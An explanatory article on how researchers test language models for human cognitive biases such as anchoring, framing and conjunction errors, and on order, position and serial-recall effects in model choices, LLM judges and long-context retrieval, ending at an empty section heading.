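# Testing language models for human cognitive biases, and what a match shows

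## What a cognitive bias is and how a language model is tested for one

A cognitive bias is a systematic shift in judgement caused by something that should not matter, or a systematic departure from a stated rule. One such rule is Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Psychologists have studied these biases in people for more than half a century, mostly with short written problems. Researchers can give almost the same problems to a large language model, the kind of system that generates text in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and see whether its answers shift as people's do.

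*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) includes one such test. The model plays a marketing manager at a telecommunications company who has to allocate a budget for promoting a new service package on social media. It picks one of eleven levels, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. The other version is identical except that the model must first answer whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. A computer program supplied the 87, which has no connection with telecommunications or advertising.

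The version without the number is the control prompt, and the version with it is the treatment prompt. They differ only in the feature meant to cause the bias. If a model picks 30% in the control and 60% in the treatment, and its answers shift in the same way across many such pairs, the number is the likely cause. Each filled-in scenario is called an item.

Nobody knows the right budget, so the normative baseline, meaning the answer or rule against which a response counts as biased, is only that the two answers should agree. A model that picks 100% both times passes, even if 100% is a bad choice. People's estimates tend to drift towards a number they have just considered, so a move from 30% to 60% is in the human direction, and a move from 30% to 10% would be a reversed bias. Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models for 30 biases and found a reversal for status-quo bias, the preference for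 leaving things as they are. On average, the models leaned towards change.

### The heuristics-and-biases experiments

Most of these tests derive from the work of the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), they argued that people use a few heuristics, or rules of thumb, to judge probabilities and quantities, and that these are generally useful but sometimes lead to large and predictable errors.

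Anchoring is the pull of an initial value on a later estimate. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got 10 and 45% in the group that got 65. Payment for accuracy did not reduce the effect. The budget test copies this two-step design but doesn't tell the model where its number, 87, came from, whereas Tversky and Kahneman's subjects watched the wheel spin and could see that the number had nothing to do with the question. A manager whose colleague asks "more than 87%?" might reasonably take the figure as a hint about what is usual.

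Availability is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, subjects heard lists of well-known men and women and then judged whether each list had more men or women. They wrongly picked whichever sex had the more famous names.

Base-rate neglect means ignoring how common a category is when judging whether a particular case belongs to it. Subjects read personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from 100 engineers and lawyers, and gave the probability that each sketch described an engineer. Some believed that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others the reverse. Bayes' rule is simplest here in odds:

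odds after reading the sketch = odds before reading it × strength of the sketch as evidence

Before reading the sketch, one set of subjects has odds of 70/30 on "engineer" and the other has 30/70. Both sets read the same sketch, so it should multiply their odds by the same factor. However telling the sketch is, the first set's odds should therefore still be (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.44, times the second's. But the two sets gave essentially the same answers. For one sketch, written to carry no relevant information, both put the probability at 50%.

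The conjunction fallacy is the judgement that two things together are more probable than one of them alone. It breaks the rule that P(A and B) can never exceed P(B). In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate with a history of concern about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that she is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most of the students (85%) chose the second option. When another group chose which statement to bet on, 56% made the same error. Graduate students who had taken several statistics courses rated each statement on a scale, and 36% of them made the error.

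A framing effect occurs when people choose differently because the same options are described in different words. The standard example, from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), is a choice between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. One saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the respondents who read this version, 72% chose the certain option, but only 22% of another group chose it when it was described as 400 people dying. The article connects this reversal to a wider theory of how people value gains and losses. That theory includes loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, which is why people are reluctant to accept an even bet on a coin toss.

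Some baselines in these experiments are stricter than others. Bayes' rule gives an exact ratio for the engineers and lawyers. The conjunction rule only forbids rating two events together as more probable than either one alone. The framing problem and the budget test require only consistent answers.

### Whether a human bias is an error

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long objected that many of these baselines are wrong. In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (2018), he argues that researchers are themselves biased toward seeing systematic error where there is only random error or no verifiable error.

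Gigerenzer's best case is the disease problem. It always states both outcomes of the risky programme, but for the certain one it says only that 200 people will be saved and doesn't mention the other 400. Many respondents take this to mean that *at least* 200 will be saved. On that reading the certain programme is better, so choosing it is not a mistake. Several teams tested this by completing the sentence ("200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved"), and the framing effect disappeared in one study after another. Gigerenzer makes a related point about surgery. In an experiment on how speakers choose their words, 80–94% described an operation by its survival rate when fewer patients would survive without it. A patient who reacts to "90% survive" differently from "10% die" may therefore be responding to real information about what the doctor thinks.

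Gigerenzer makes a different kind of argument about base rates. Suppose that 10% of people have a disease, and that a test detects 90% of cases but also wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. Most people cannot work out the chance that someone with a positive result is ill. The problem is easy when it is stated in counts. Of 100 people, 10 are ill, and 9 of them test positive. Of the 90 who are healthy, 9 also test positive, so 9 of the 18 people with positive results are ill. In a study of 160 gynaecologists, 21% solved a similar problem about mammograms when it was stated in probabilities, and 87% did so after training in turning probabilities into counts. This shows that training can correct the error, which matters to Gigerenzer because others had compared biases to visual illusions that teaching cannot remove. It does not show that the answers the other 79% gave before training were right.

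Misreading the question doesn't explain every bias. Tversky and Kahneman considered that people might take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is *not* a feminist. They reworded it as "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% of a new group still rated the conjunction more probable. Misreading may explain some of the original 85%, but not most of it.

A second reply comes from rational analysis, an approach associated with the psychologist John Anderson, which explains a habit of thought as a good solution to a problem the mind faces in its usual surroundings. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, also count the time and effort that thinking takes. On their account, a person who adjusts from an anchor should stop once the gain in accuracy no longer justifies the effort, so some error remains even when the person reasons sensibly.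 In two experiments, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) found that people adjusted less when the penalty for taking time was high and more when the penalty for errors was high, whether they or the experimenter had supplied the anchor. This result fits poorly with the wheel-of-fortune experiment, where payment made no difference. Lieder (2020) extends the argument to availability.

This defence may not carry over to language models. A person saves time by stopping the adjustment early, but a model that answers with a single number does the same amount of computation whether or not that number is close to the anchor.

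The dispute over baselines also applies to tests of language models. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) illustrates one bias with two strangers, an electrician and a therapist. One wears overalls and boots, and the other wears dress trousers and a shirt. The researchers count it as biased to guess that the second is the therapist, since either could be. But if electricians wear overalls more often than therapists do, the clothes are evidence, and Bayes' rule favours that guess. Another example offers a choice between a sure 100 coins and a gamble worth 150 on average. The researchers treat choosing the sure 100 as a sign of bias, although a cautious person can prefer it without breaking any rule of rational choice.

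### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In its first and longest stage of training, it repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous collection of mostly human-written text. After each prediction, the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that came next more probable. The resulting model is good at continuing text but unreliable at answering questions. Developers therefore add instruction tuning, which trains the model on examples of instructions and good answers. They usually also add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare answers and training moves the model towards those they rate highly. A reasoning model is further trained to write out reasoning before it answers, typically on mathematics or programming problems where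 a computer can check the result and reward success.

Human biases could enter at several of these points. The text contains people's anchored estimates and reactions to framing, but also textbooks that explain the Linda problem and give the right answer. The people who rate answers have biases too. Malberg and colleagues think training probably passes such biases on, but a test of finished models cannot show which stage introduced them.

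The prompt is the text that a researcher gives the model. The context window is the largest amount of text, prompt and answer together, that the model can take into account at once. A new context contains nothing from the earlier exchange unless the researcher puts it there. Malberg and colleagues use this by sending the control and treatment prompts separately, so that the model never sees one while answering the other. A single model can therefore serve as both groups, whereas Tversky and Kahneman had to give different numbers to different groups of people because people can't deliberately forget an anchor. In the budget test, the model first reasons freely about the options and chooses one, and a follow-up prompt then extracts the choice from what it wrote.

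There is also an element of chance. At each step the model gives every possible next token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw favours the front-runner. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

If two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the model picks the first about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 88% at 0.5, and more than 99% at 0.2. At a temperature of zero, by convention, it always picks the top-scoring token. Malberg and colleagues ran their tests at zero. Repeating an item at that setting adds almost nothing, so the variety has to come from writing many different items. Knipper and colleagues varied the temperature between 0.2 and 0.8 for 20 of their 45 models. At such settings a model can give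 different answers to the same item, so a single reply is weak evidence of what it usually does.

### What the tests are for

Researchers run these tests for three main reasons: to judge a model as an adviser, to describe its character, and to find out whether it can stand in for people in research. The same result can be good for one purpose and bad for another. Suppose a model takes the wheel-of-fortune test and estimates 30% whichever number comes up. It has ignored an irrelevant number, as an adviser should, but it has failed as a substitute for human subjects, whose median estimates were 25% and 45% depending on the number.

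If a model will be used as an adviser, the evidence has to concern its errors and their consequences. The normative baseline must be defensible, and human data are irrelevant. A high bias score is not enough by itself. Gigerenzer cites a search through hundreds of studies of framing in people, which found little evidence that attention to framing had harmed anyone's health, finances or happiness. Someone who wants a model's help with budgets needs to know how far an irrelevant number shifts its budgets and what the difference would cost. Malberg and colleagues warn that no benchmark, including theirs, replaces testing a model on the task it will be used for.

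To describe a model's character, a researcher needs evidence that its behaviour is stable. A model described as risk-averse, for example, should avoid risk in questions about medicine as well as coins, and should still do so when the questions are reworded. The questions need not have right answers, because the researcher may want to measure how much the model explores unfamiliar options (a behavioural metric) rather than how much reward it earns (a performance metric). For this purpose, a bias opposite to the human one is as informative as a human bias if it appears in every wording.

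A language model that stands in for people has to reproduce their mistakes as well as their correct answers. Knipper and colleagues note that developers already build language models into systems meant to simulate human judgement, and that an unbiased model would be a poor choice for these systems. Testing a model for this use requires human answers to the same items, and the model's bias must match people's in size as well as direction. If a model's estimates went from 10% to 80% on the wheel-of-fortune test, they would move in the same direction as people's estimates, but by 70 points instead of 20. The spread of answers also matters, because a model that always gives the median human answer leaves out the people who answered differently.

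## Measuring order effects in choices and judgements

The order of the options in a question is usually as irrelevant as the 87% in the budget test. Order is easier to vary, because a researcher can reorder any list without writing a new scenario. Much of the research on order is about whether language models show a primacy effect, a term researchers use for three different things.

### Three effects called primacy

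People who hear a list and then repeat it tend to remember the first items better than the middle ones, which is called primacy in recall. Asch (1946), in *Forming Impressions of Personality*, found a primacy effect in impressions of people. When a description ran from favourable traits to unfavourable ones, or the reverse, the early traits did more to shape what his subjects thought of the person. This can happen even when someone remembers every trait. The effect may be modest, since FORRT's *Forming impressions of personality*, an entry in a database of replications, includes one later study that found a small one. People also tend to choose what comes first, for instance by clicking on the top search results whether or not they are the most relevant.

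Researchers often cite one of these effects as evidence for another. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Primacy Effect of ChatGPT*, cite Asch for the finding that people recall the start of a list better, then measure which label a model picks from a menu. Hämäläinen (2025), in *On Psychology of AI*, repeats Asch's design with language models and describes the label experiment as earlier research on the same topic. But a model may always pick option A even if it can recall all the options, or may forget the middle of a long list and still choose fairly between two candidates.

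### Shuffling the options and asking again

The basic test for order effects in choices is to ask a question, shuffle the options (or swap them, if there are only two), ask again in a new context, and count how often the answer changes. This count doesn't show which positions are chosen more often, so the researcher also tallies the positions of the chosen options over many shuffled questions. If only content matters, the choices should spread evenly over the positions.

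In 2023, Wang and colleagues tested whether shuffling the list of possible labels changed the answers of gpt-3.5-turbo, then a standard ChatGPT model, at a temperature of zero. In the Banking77 dataset, the labels are things a bank customer might want, such as "change pin", "card arrival" or "activate my card", and the model had to pick the one that fitted a message such as "I need a new PIN." Shuffling changed the answer for 35.7% of the messages. On TACRED, where the model picks one of 42 labels for how two things in a sentence are related, it changed 87.9% of the answers. Two random picks from 42 labels would differ about 98% of the time, so the model was not much more consistent than random guessing.

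Shuffling the labels changed 69.3% of answers on a set of Reddit comments with 28 emotion labels, but only 32.8% on a set of spoken-style requests with 60 labels, so the number of labels doesn't explain the difference. Wang and colleagues think task difficulty matters more, since a model that cannot tell the labels apart by meaning has little besides their order to base its answer on.

They also trained BERT, an older and smaller language model, to sort the same texts, and its answers never changed. This result is weaker than it looks, because a classifier of this kind has one fixed output for each label and does not take a list of labels as input, so shuffling the list could not change its answers.

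To measure how unevenly the choices fall, Wang and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions. Let *P*ᵢ be the share of choices that fall on position *i*, *U*ᵢ the share under an even spread, and *M*ᵢ the average of the two. Then

JS = ½ Σᵢ *P*ᵢ log₂(*P*ᵢ/*M*ᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ *U*ᵢ log₂(*U*ᵢ/*M*ᵢ)

Suppose a model with two options picks the first 75% of the time. *P* is (0.75, 0.25), *U* is (0.5, 0.5) and *M* is (0.625, 0.375). The first sum is about 0.051 and the second about 0.047, so the score is their average, about 0.049 bits. A model that always picked the first option would score 0.311 with two options and about 0.92 with 42, so scores from menus of different lengths are hard to compare.

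Wang and colleagues report that gpt-3.5-turbo scored 57.9% on this measure for TACRED and 18.8% for Banking77, choosing early labels more often than an even spread would give. BERT scored about 2% rather than zero because a finite sample is never perfectly even. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason in writing before it answers, left gpt-3.5-turbo's scores almost unchanged at 57.6% and 18.6%.

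Other models of that period behaved differently. Eicher and Irgolič (2024), in *Reducing Selection Bias in Large Language Models*, asked two models to pick any three items from a list of letters or numbers. gpt-3.5-turbo often returned the first three in their original order. With a list of five, this would happen by chance 1.7% of the time. Anthropic's claude-instant-1.2 seldom did this, and with short lists it avoided the first position and favoured the third.

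### Asch's design with three chatbots

Hämäläinen's experiments come closer to what Asch studied. A program generated 200 pairs of job candidates, drawing three favourable and three unfavourable adjectives from Asch's list of opposites for each pair. One candidate might be "humorous, strong, important, restrained, ungenerous, unreliable", and the other had the same six adjectives with the unfavourable three first. Hämäläinen gave the pairs to GPT-4o (the ChatGPT model), Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in January 2025. In the first experiment, the model read both descriptions and chose whom to interview. In the second, it rated each candidate from 1 to 5 in a separate prompt, and Hämäläinen compared the two ratings.

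| Outcome, % of 200 pairs | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Choosing between the two** | | | |
| Favourable traits first | 65.5 | 47.5 | 0 |
| Unfavourable traits first | 31 | 47.5 | 0 |
| No preference | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Refused | 1.5 | 0 | 100 |
| **Rating each one alone** | | | |
| Favourable traits first | 9.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Unfavourable traits first | 23 | 59 | 17.5 |
| Equal ratings | 67.5 | 39.5 | 77.5 |

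Asch's subjects gave more weight to the early traits, so a human-like bias would favour the candidate whose favourable traits come first. Only ChatGPT showed this bias, and only when choosing between the two candidates. When the models rated each candidate alone, all three showed the opposite bias. Gemini gave the higher rating to the candidate whose unfavourable traits came first in 118 pairs, and to the other candidate in 3. Claude usually rated the two equally, but it rated the candidate whose unfavourable traits came first higher in 35 pairs and the other higher in 10.

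When Claude refused to choose in the first experiment, it replied that the two candidates had the same characteristics in a different order. That is the right answer under the normative baseline, so the refusals should count for more than they do in the table. Hämäläinen suspects that they came from a safeguard against this kind of question.

The second experiment is the better test of impressions because the model doesn't choose between candidates, and only the order of the traits can matter. Its results don't support the idea that these models form impressions as Asch's subjects did. But each experiment used only one wording of the prompt, and ChatGPT's order effect changed direction between them, so neither result provides much evidence of how the models would treat a real application.

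### How order can hide a real preference

Order also matters in studies of other effects. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI AI Bias*, tested whether models prefer products with AI-written descriptions to the same products with human-written ones. They presented every pair in both orders so that neither type of description benefited from coming first. This prevents order effects from creating a false preference for one type, though it can also hide a real preference.

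Suppose that in 80% of trials a model takes the first item whatever it is, and that in the other 20% it judges by content and prefers type A nine times out of ten. In the 80%, type A comes first half the time, so it wins half of those trials. The result is

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

In an example from Laurito and colleagues, a 90% preference for type A shrinks to 58% when 80% of choices ignore content and go to the first item. Researchers can't observe that share directly. They see only how often the first item won, and some of those wins are choices by content that happened to fall on the first item. If the first item won 80% of the time in trials balanced across both orders, order drove 60% of the choices, and the measured preference for type A would be 66%.

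In experiments, Llama-3-70b picked the first of two product descriptions 83% of the time, and GPT-4 picked it 75% of the time. The smaller Llama-3-8b picked the first product 63% of the time, but when it chose between abstracts of scientific papers, it picked the first only 17% of the time. When a model has order biases this large, a finding of "no preference" is weak evidence that it really has no preference.

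The example also assumes that order decides a random 80% of the trials, which may be wrong. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), models judged which of two texts students would find easier to understand. They showed position bias mostly on pairs that teachers' earlier judgements had placed close together. If order mainly settles near-ties, the hidden preference in the remaining cases is probably weaker than 90%.

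### Flips, positions and letters

An imbalance score mixes two things: how often order changes an answer, and how strongly the changed answers favour one position. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, found an exact way to separate them. They ask a four-option question four times and rotate the options, so that each option appears once as A, once as B, once as C and once as D. A model that sticks to one option therefore gives each letter once. A model that answers "A" all four times has picked four different options. Only questions whose answers change can make the overall tally uneven, and it follows that

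unevenness of all answers = flip rate × unevenness of answers to the questions that flip

Here the flip rate is the share of questions whose answer changes in any rotation of the options, and unevenness is the standard deviation of the shares of answers given to each letter. One model might flip on 40% of questions and answer "A" 40% of the time on those, with the rest spread evenly over the other letters. Another might flip on only 10% but answer "A" 85% of the time on those, with the rest also spread evenly. Both would answer "A" 31% of the time overall and have an unevenness of 0.035, although reordering the options changes the first model's answers on four times as many questions.

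Across 41 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and 12 benchmarks, the flip rate was lower where accuracy was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.95. The unevenness of the flipped answers was much more weakly correlated with accuracy, at −0.33. Flips were concentrated on questions where the model gave its top two options nearly equal probabilities.

Rotating the options cannot show whether a model favours the first position or the letter A, because the first option is always labelled A. One solution is to change the labels and leave the options where they are. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term options, swapping the order in one test and replacing the labels a and b with x and y in another. For time horizons of one to five years, several model families changed their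 answer in more than half of the pairs when the order changed. New labels also changed some answers in that range, but most models were almost perfectly stable at the horizons that served as anchors. Position also mattered more than the letter in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), in which three models guessed the answers to legal questions from the options alone while the researchers moved the correct option through all four positions.

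### How far current models show the effect

On ordinary multiple-choice questions, the order effect has become hard to detect in some recent commercial models. Ok and colleagues gave three OpenAI models questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and asked for a one-letter reply. Over four rotations of the answer options, GPT-6.1 Sol changed its answer on 3.6% of questions and GPT-6 Luna on 34.2%. When Luna was asked the same question twice in the same order, it changed its answer 16.8% of the time, compared with 21.0% when the order changed. For Sol, the two rates were 1.7% and 1.6%. Most of the changes were therefore ordinary randomness rather than an effect of order. A test that doesn't repeat questions in the same order can't detect this randomness.

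Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, gave open-weight models lists of 5 to 160 options. As the lists grew, the models became less accurate and their choices shifted towards the front. A correct answer late in the list also became less likely to displace a wrong one that the model already favoured. Padding the prompt with up to 7,520 irrelevant tokens did not have the same effect, so the length of the text alone cannot explain these changes.

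Most of the evidence on recent models concerns their use as judges. Developers often ask a model which of two answers is better, because human graders are slow and expensive. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026 and measured how far each one's rate of choosing the first answer was from 50%. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that human experts have compared, the difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. Newer and larger models did not always do better. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, was 1.3 points from 50%, much closer than GPT-5.4.

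Asking the same question twice doesn't reveal this bias. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 for agreement with itself on repeated runs, the highest of any judge, because it favoured the same position each time. The distance from 50% can also miss order effects, because a judge that flips equally often towards the first and the second answer scores zero. Norman and colleagues therefore counted flips too. For the 16 judges they tested this way, the median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench.

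Other tasks produce more reversed verdicts. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges had to choose between two summaries and could not call them equal. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed 24% of GPT-OSS-120b's verdicts and 53% of DeepSeek-V3.1's, with the other two judges in between. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares chatbot answers containing advertising, found an average error of 31.4% after a swap across eight judges, and 24.4% for the best judge.

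The size of a model's order effect can vary by task. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points from an even split in Norman and colleagues' test. On a set of summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), however, 908 of its verdicts changed when the order of the summaries was swapped. It showed a very strong recency effect, choosing the second summary both times in 794 of those cases and the first both times in only one.

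Results also differ on which position models favour in hiring tests. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) found that models favoured the first of two candidates when both were good, the later one when both were poor, and the middle one of three. Rozado (2026) found that most models preferred the first-listed candidate when being chosen was good for the candidate. But Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found that all four open-weight models they tested picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra chose it less than half the time when it came first. In lists of four, the strongest résumé did best in last place, whether the researchers had weakened the others by removing required qualifications or strengthened the best by adding desirable ones. The quality of the candidates therefore doesn't seem to explain why these results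 differ from those of the earlier studies.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, lending and medical triage. When the models ranked four people, being listed first in the prompt improved a person's rank by 0.11 of a place, a small effect but at least comparable to the largest effect of race measured in the same rankings. When the applications were identical except for a name or a hobby, and ties were allowed, the models declared a tie every time. Forced-choice tests may therefore partly measure how a model chooses when it has no reason to prefer any option and cannot declare a tie. Allowing ties does not fully solve the problem, since Roy and colleagues also allowed ties in their pairs.

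Most of these results describe models that answer without extended reasoning. Norman and colleagues switched off reasoning in the seven judges that had it built in, and Vohra and Ravikiran did so wherever the provider allowed. The failure of chain-of-thought prompting in 2023 is weak evidence of how a modern reasoning model would behave.

### Remedies and what they cost

The usual remedy for order effects in judges is to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the verdict is the same. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) uses this rule with GPT-5.1 as the judge. The rule doubles the number of calls and loses data. If a judge flips on 30% of pairs, at most 70% will have a winner. The lost pairs are probably the close ones, which matter most to a developer comparing two similar systems.

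When a question has more than two options, testing only two orders often fails to show that the answer depends on order. *Maya a1* (2026) tested a decision model that, unlike a chatbot, does not generate its answer token by token. Among the questions whose answers depended on order, two random orders revealed this for 56% of those with five options and 48% of those with twelve. Four orders revealed it for 92% and 82%. Testing every order soon becomes impractical, since four options have 24 orders and ten have more than 3.6 million. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) reports worst-case accuracy, the share of questions that a model answers correctly in every order, and notes that testing only a sample of orders can overestimate this share but not underestimate it.

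Averaging over orders can improve the answers as well as the measurement. Lin and colleagues combined a model's answers over several shuffles of 160 options, which raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on two datasets, one of them medical. Splitting the list into small groups and running a knockout among the winners raised it by about as much. Both methods need extra computation for every question.

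Ok and colleagues compared averaging with a method that needs less computation, on questions with at least three options. This method estimates a model's general preference for each letter from 5% of the questions, then divides it out of the probabilities for the rest. Averaging asks each question in a given order and in reverse, and picks the option with the highest combined probability. Before any correction, moving every correct answer to the same letter could change a model's accuracy by 16.7 points on average, depending on the letter. Dividing out the letter preference cut this to 9.6 points, and combining two orders cut it to 8.2. Dividing out the preference changed which letters the unstable answers landed on, but it left the flip rate unchanged.

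Combining two orders reduced flips and raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but the share of questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points. A developer who measured only stability would have counted these consistent errors as improvements. Both methods also need the model's probabilities for each option, which many commercial providers do not reveal.

An employer can have the model score each résumé separately instead of comparing candidates. Roy and colleagues found that scores from 0 to 100 responded to missing qualifications better than yes-or-no decisions did. But the scores need calibration, because the cutoff that best matched a model's own shortlisting decisions was 53 for one model and 73 for two others. Scoring people separately also removes only the effect of candidate order. In Hämäläinen's second experiment, the models rated each person alone,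 and the order of the adjectives still changed many of the ratings.

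## Testing memory for lists and finding the source of primacy

Psychologists often study memory for lists with free recall, in which a person reads or hears a list of words and then names as many as possible in any order. People usually do best on the first and last words, so a plot of their recall against position is U-shaped. Language models can produce a similar curve, and researchers have trained small models only on random lists to find out why.

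### Three measures of recall

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, score models with three measures that psychologists developed for people. Suppose the list is "lamp, river, coat, apple, drum", and four people recall it like this:

| Person | Words in the order recalled | Positions on the list |
|---|---|---|
| A | lamp, river, drum | 1, 2, 5 |
| B | drum, lamp, river | 5, 1, 2 |
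| C | lamp, river, coat | 1, 2, 3 |
| D | drum, apple, lamp | 5, 4, 1 |

The serial position curve gives the share of trials in which people recalled the item at each position:

*P*(*i*) = (1/*N*) Σₙ *R*ₙ,ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of trials, and *R*ₙ,ᵢ is 1 if the item at position *i* was recalled at any point in trial *n* and 0 otherwise. All four people recalled "lamp", three recalled "river", one recalled "coat", one recalled "apple" and three recalled "drum", so the curve runs 100%, 75%, 25%, 25%, 75%.

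The probability of first recall counts only the word that each person named first. Two people began with "lamp" and two with "drum", so the probability is 50% for positions 1 and 5 and zero for the other positions.

The conditional response probability describes moves from one recalled word to the next. For each distance along the list, it is the number of moves people made divided by the number they could have made. A distance of +1 means a move to the next word on the list. A made one such move, from "lamp" to "river", but then skipped "coat". B made one and C made two. D had no chance to make one, because nothing follows "drum" and D had already named "drum" before reaching "apple". That makes four moves out of five chances, or 0.8. For a distance of −1 the figure is one out of three, so these four people tended to move forwards, as people generally do.

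Recall can show primacy on one measure but not on another. Someone who recalls all five words every time, always starting with the first, "lamp", has a flat serial position curve at 100% and a probability of first recall of 100% for position 1. This person shows primacy in where they start, but not in what they remember. This is common with language models, because many recall short lists perfectly.

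### Lost in the middle

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position in the prompt. Accuracy was highest when the document came first or last. For GPT-3.5, moving it to the middle could lower accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. *Self-Describing Structured Data with Dual-Layer Guidance* (2026) recounts that models designed for long inputs had the same weakness, and that Liu and colleagues compared the curve of accuracy by position with the one from human memory. The effect became known by the title of their paper, "Lost in the Middle".

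By 2026 the effect of position had become small in this kind of test. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 20 documents and put the relevant one in each of five positions, with 500 questions in each of four languages. In English, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 6.8 for the small Qwen3-1.7B. A gap of 2.1 points is about ten questions out of 500, and some of it may be chance. Accuracy still followed a faint U-shape for most models. Gaps were often larger in other languages, reaching 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic. Extended reasoning made accuracy more even across positions.

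Li and colleagues also gave the same models multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was generally highest when the correct option came first, and it did not rise again when the correct option came last. This curve differs in shape from the one for documents, which is a reason to doubt that choosing the first option and remembering the first document have a single cause.

Twenty documents make a fairly short prompt by current standards. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed a school mathematics problem in the middle or at the end of up to 64,000 tokens of other text. When that text consisted of other problems with worked solutions, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of problems placed at the end and 8% of those in the middle. When it consisted of news and encyclopaedia articles, the model did slightly better on problems in the middle. Three of the four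 newest models were nearly as accurate in the middle of 64,000 tokens of worked problems as at the end, with a difference of no more than 6 points. But all four lost 16 to 56 points, depending on the model and the length, when the surrounding problems had no solutions.

Each of these figures comes from only 50 problems, though the largest drops are far too big to be chance. The models often seem to have solved the wrong problem. Among the five older models, 76% of the errors made when the problem was in the middle matched the correct answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% when it was at the end. Zhang and colleagues accept that distraction by similar questions may describe the failure better than position does. They also never put the problem first, so their design cannot detect primacy.

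Confusion between similar items also explains most of the errors in a test closer to human memory experiments. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4.1 pairs of invented object and location names, then asked whether particular pairs had been on the list. As the number of locations linked to each object rose from 1 to 20, the model still recognised nearly all the real pairs (97.0% at 1 location and 98.8% at 20), but the share of false, recombined pairs it accepted rose from 16.9% to 52.5%. On lists of 12 ordinary words, GPT-4.1 and two open-weight models recognised every word, so the test was too easy to reveal a serial position effect. People's serial position curves are also flatter for recognition than for recall.

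### Why a transformer favours the start before training

Most language models are transformers, which process text in layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention combines information from different tokens. For each token, the model computes a set of weights that add up to 1 and mixes the tokens' contents in those proportions. In GPT-style models, a rule called causal masking limits each token to information from itself and the tokens before it. The first token is therefore available to every later one, while the last is available only to itself.

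This asymmetry grows from layer to layer. Suppose there are three tokens, and each spreads its attention evenly over everything it can see. After one layer, the last token holds a third of each. In the second layer it again takes a third from each token, but the second token is now half made of the first, and the first still contains only itself. The first token's share of the result is

⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × ½ + ⅓ × ⅓ ≈ 0.61

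The second token's share is 0.28 and the last token's own share is 0.11.

Real transformers also have residual connections, which add attention's output to each token's existing content. If each layer keeps half of a token's own content and takes the other half from attention, the three shares after two layers become 32%, 24% and 44%, a small U-shape that appears before any training.

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) develops this kind of reasoning into an exact theory and concludes that the architecture makes the U-shape inevitable in deep transformers of this type. In its experiments, the first 100 steps of training made the dip in the middle relatively deeper. But the theory describes how strongly each position influences the output, and a model can answer correctly even when the position it needs has only a weak influence. The gaps of 2 or 3 points in large models in 2026 suggest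 that full training overcomes most of this starting bias, at least when the model has to find one document among twenty.

### Training models on random lists

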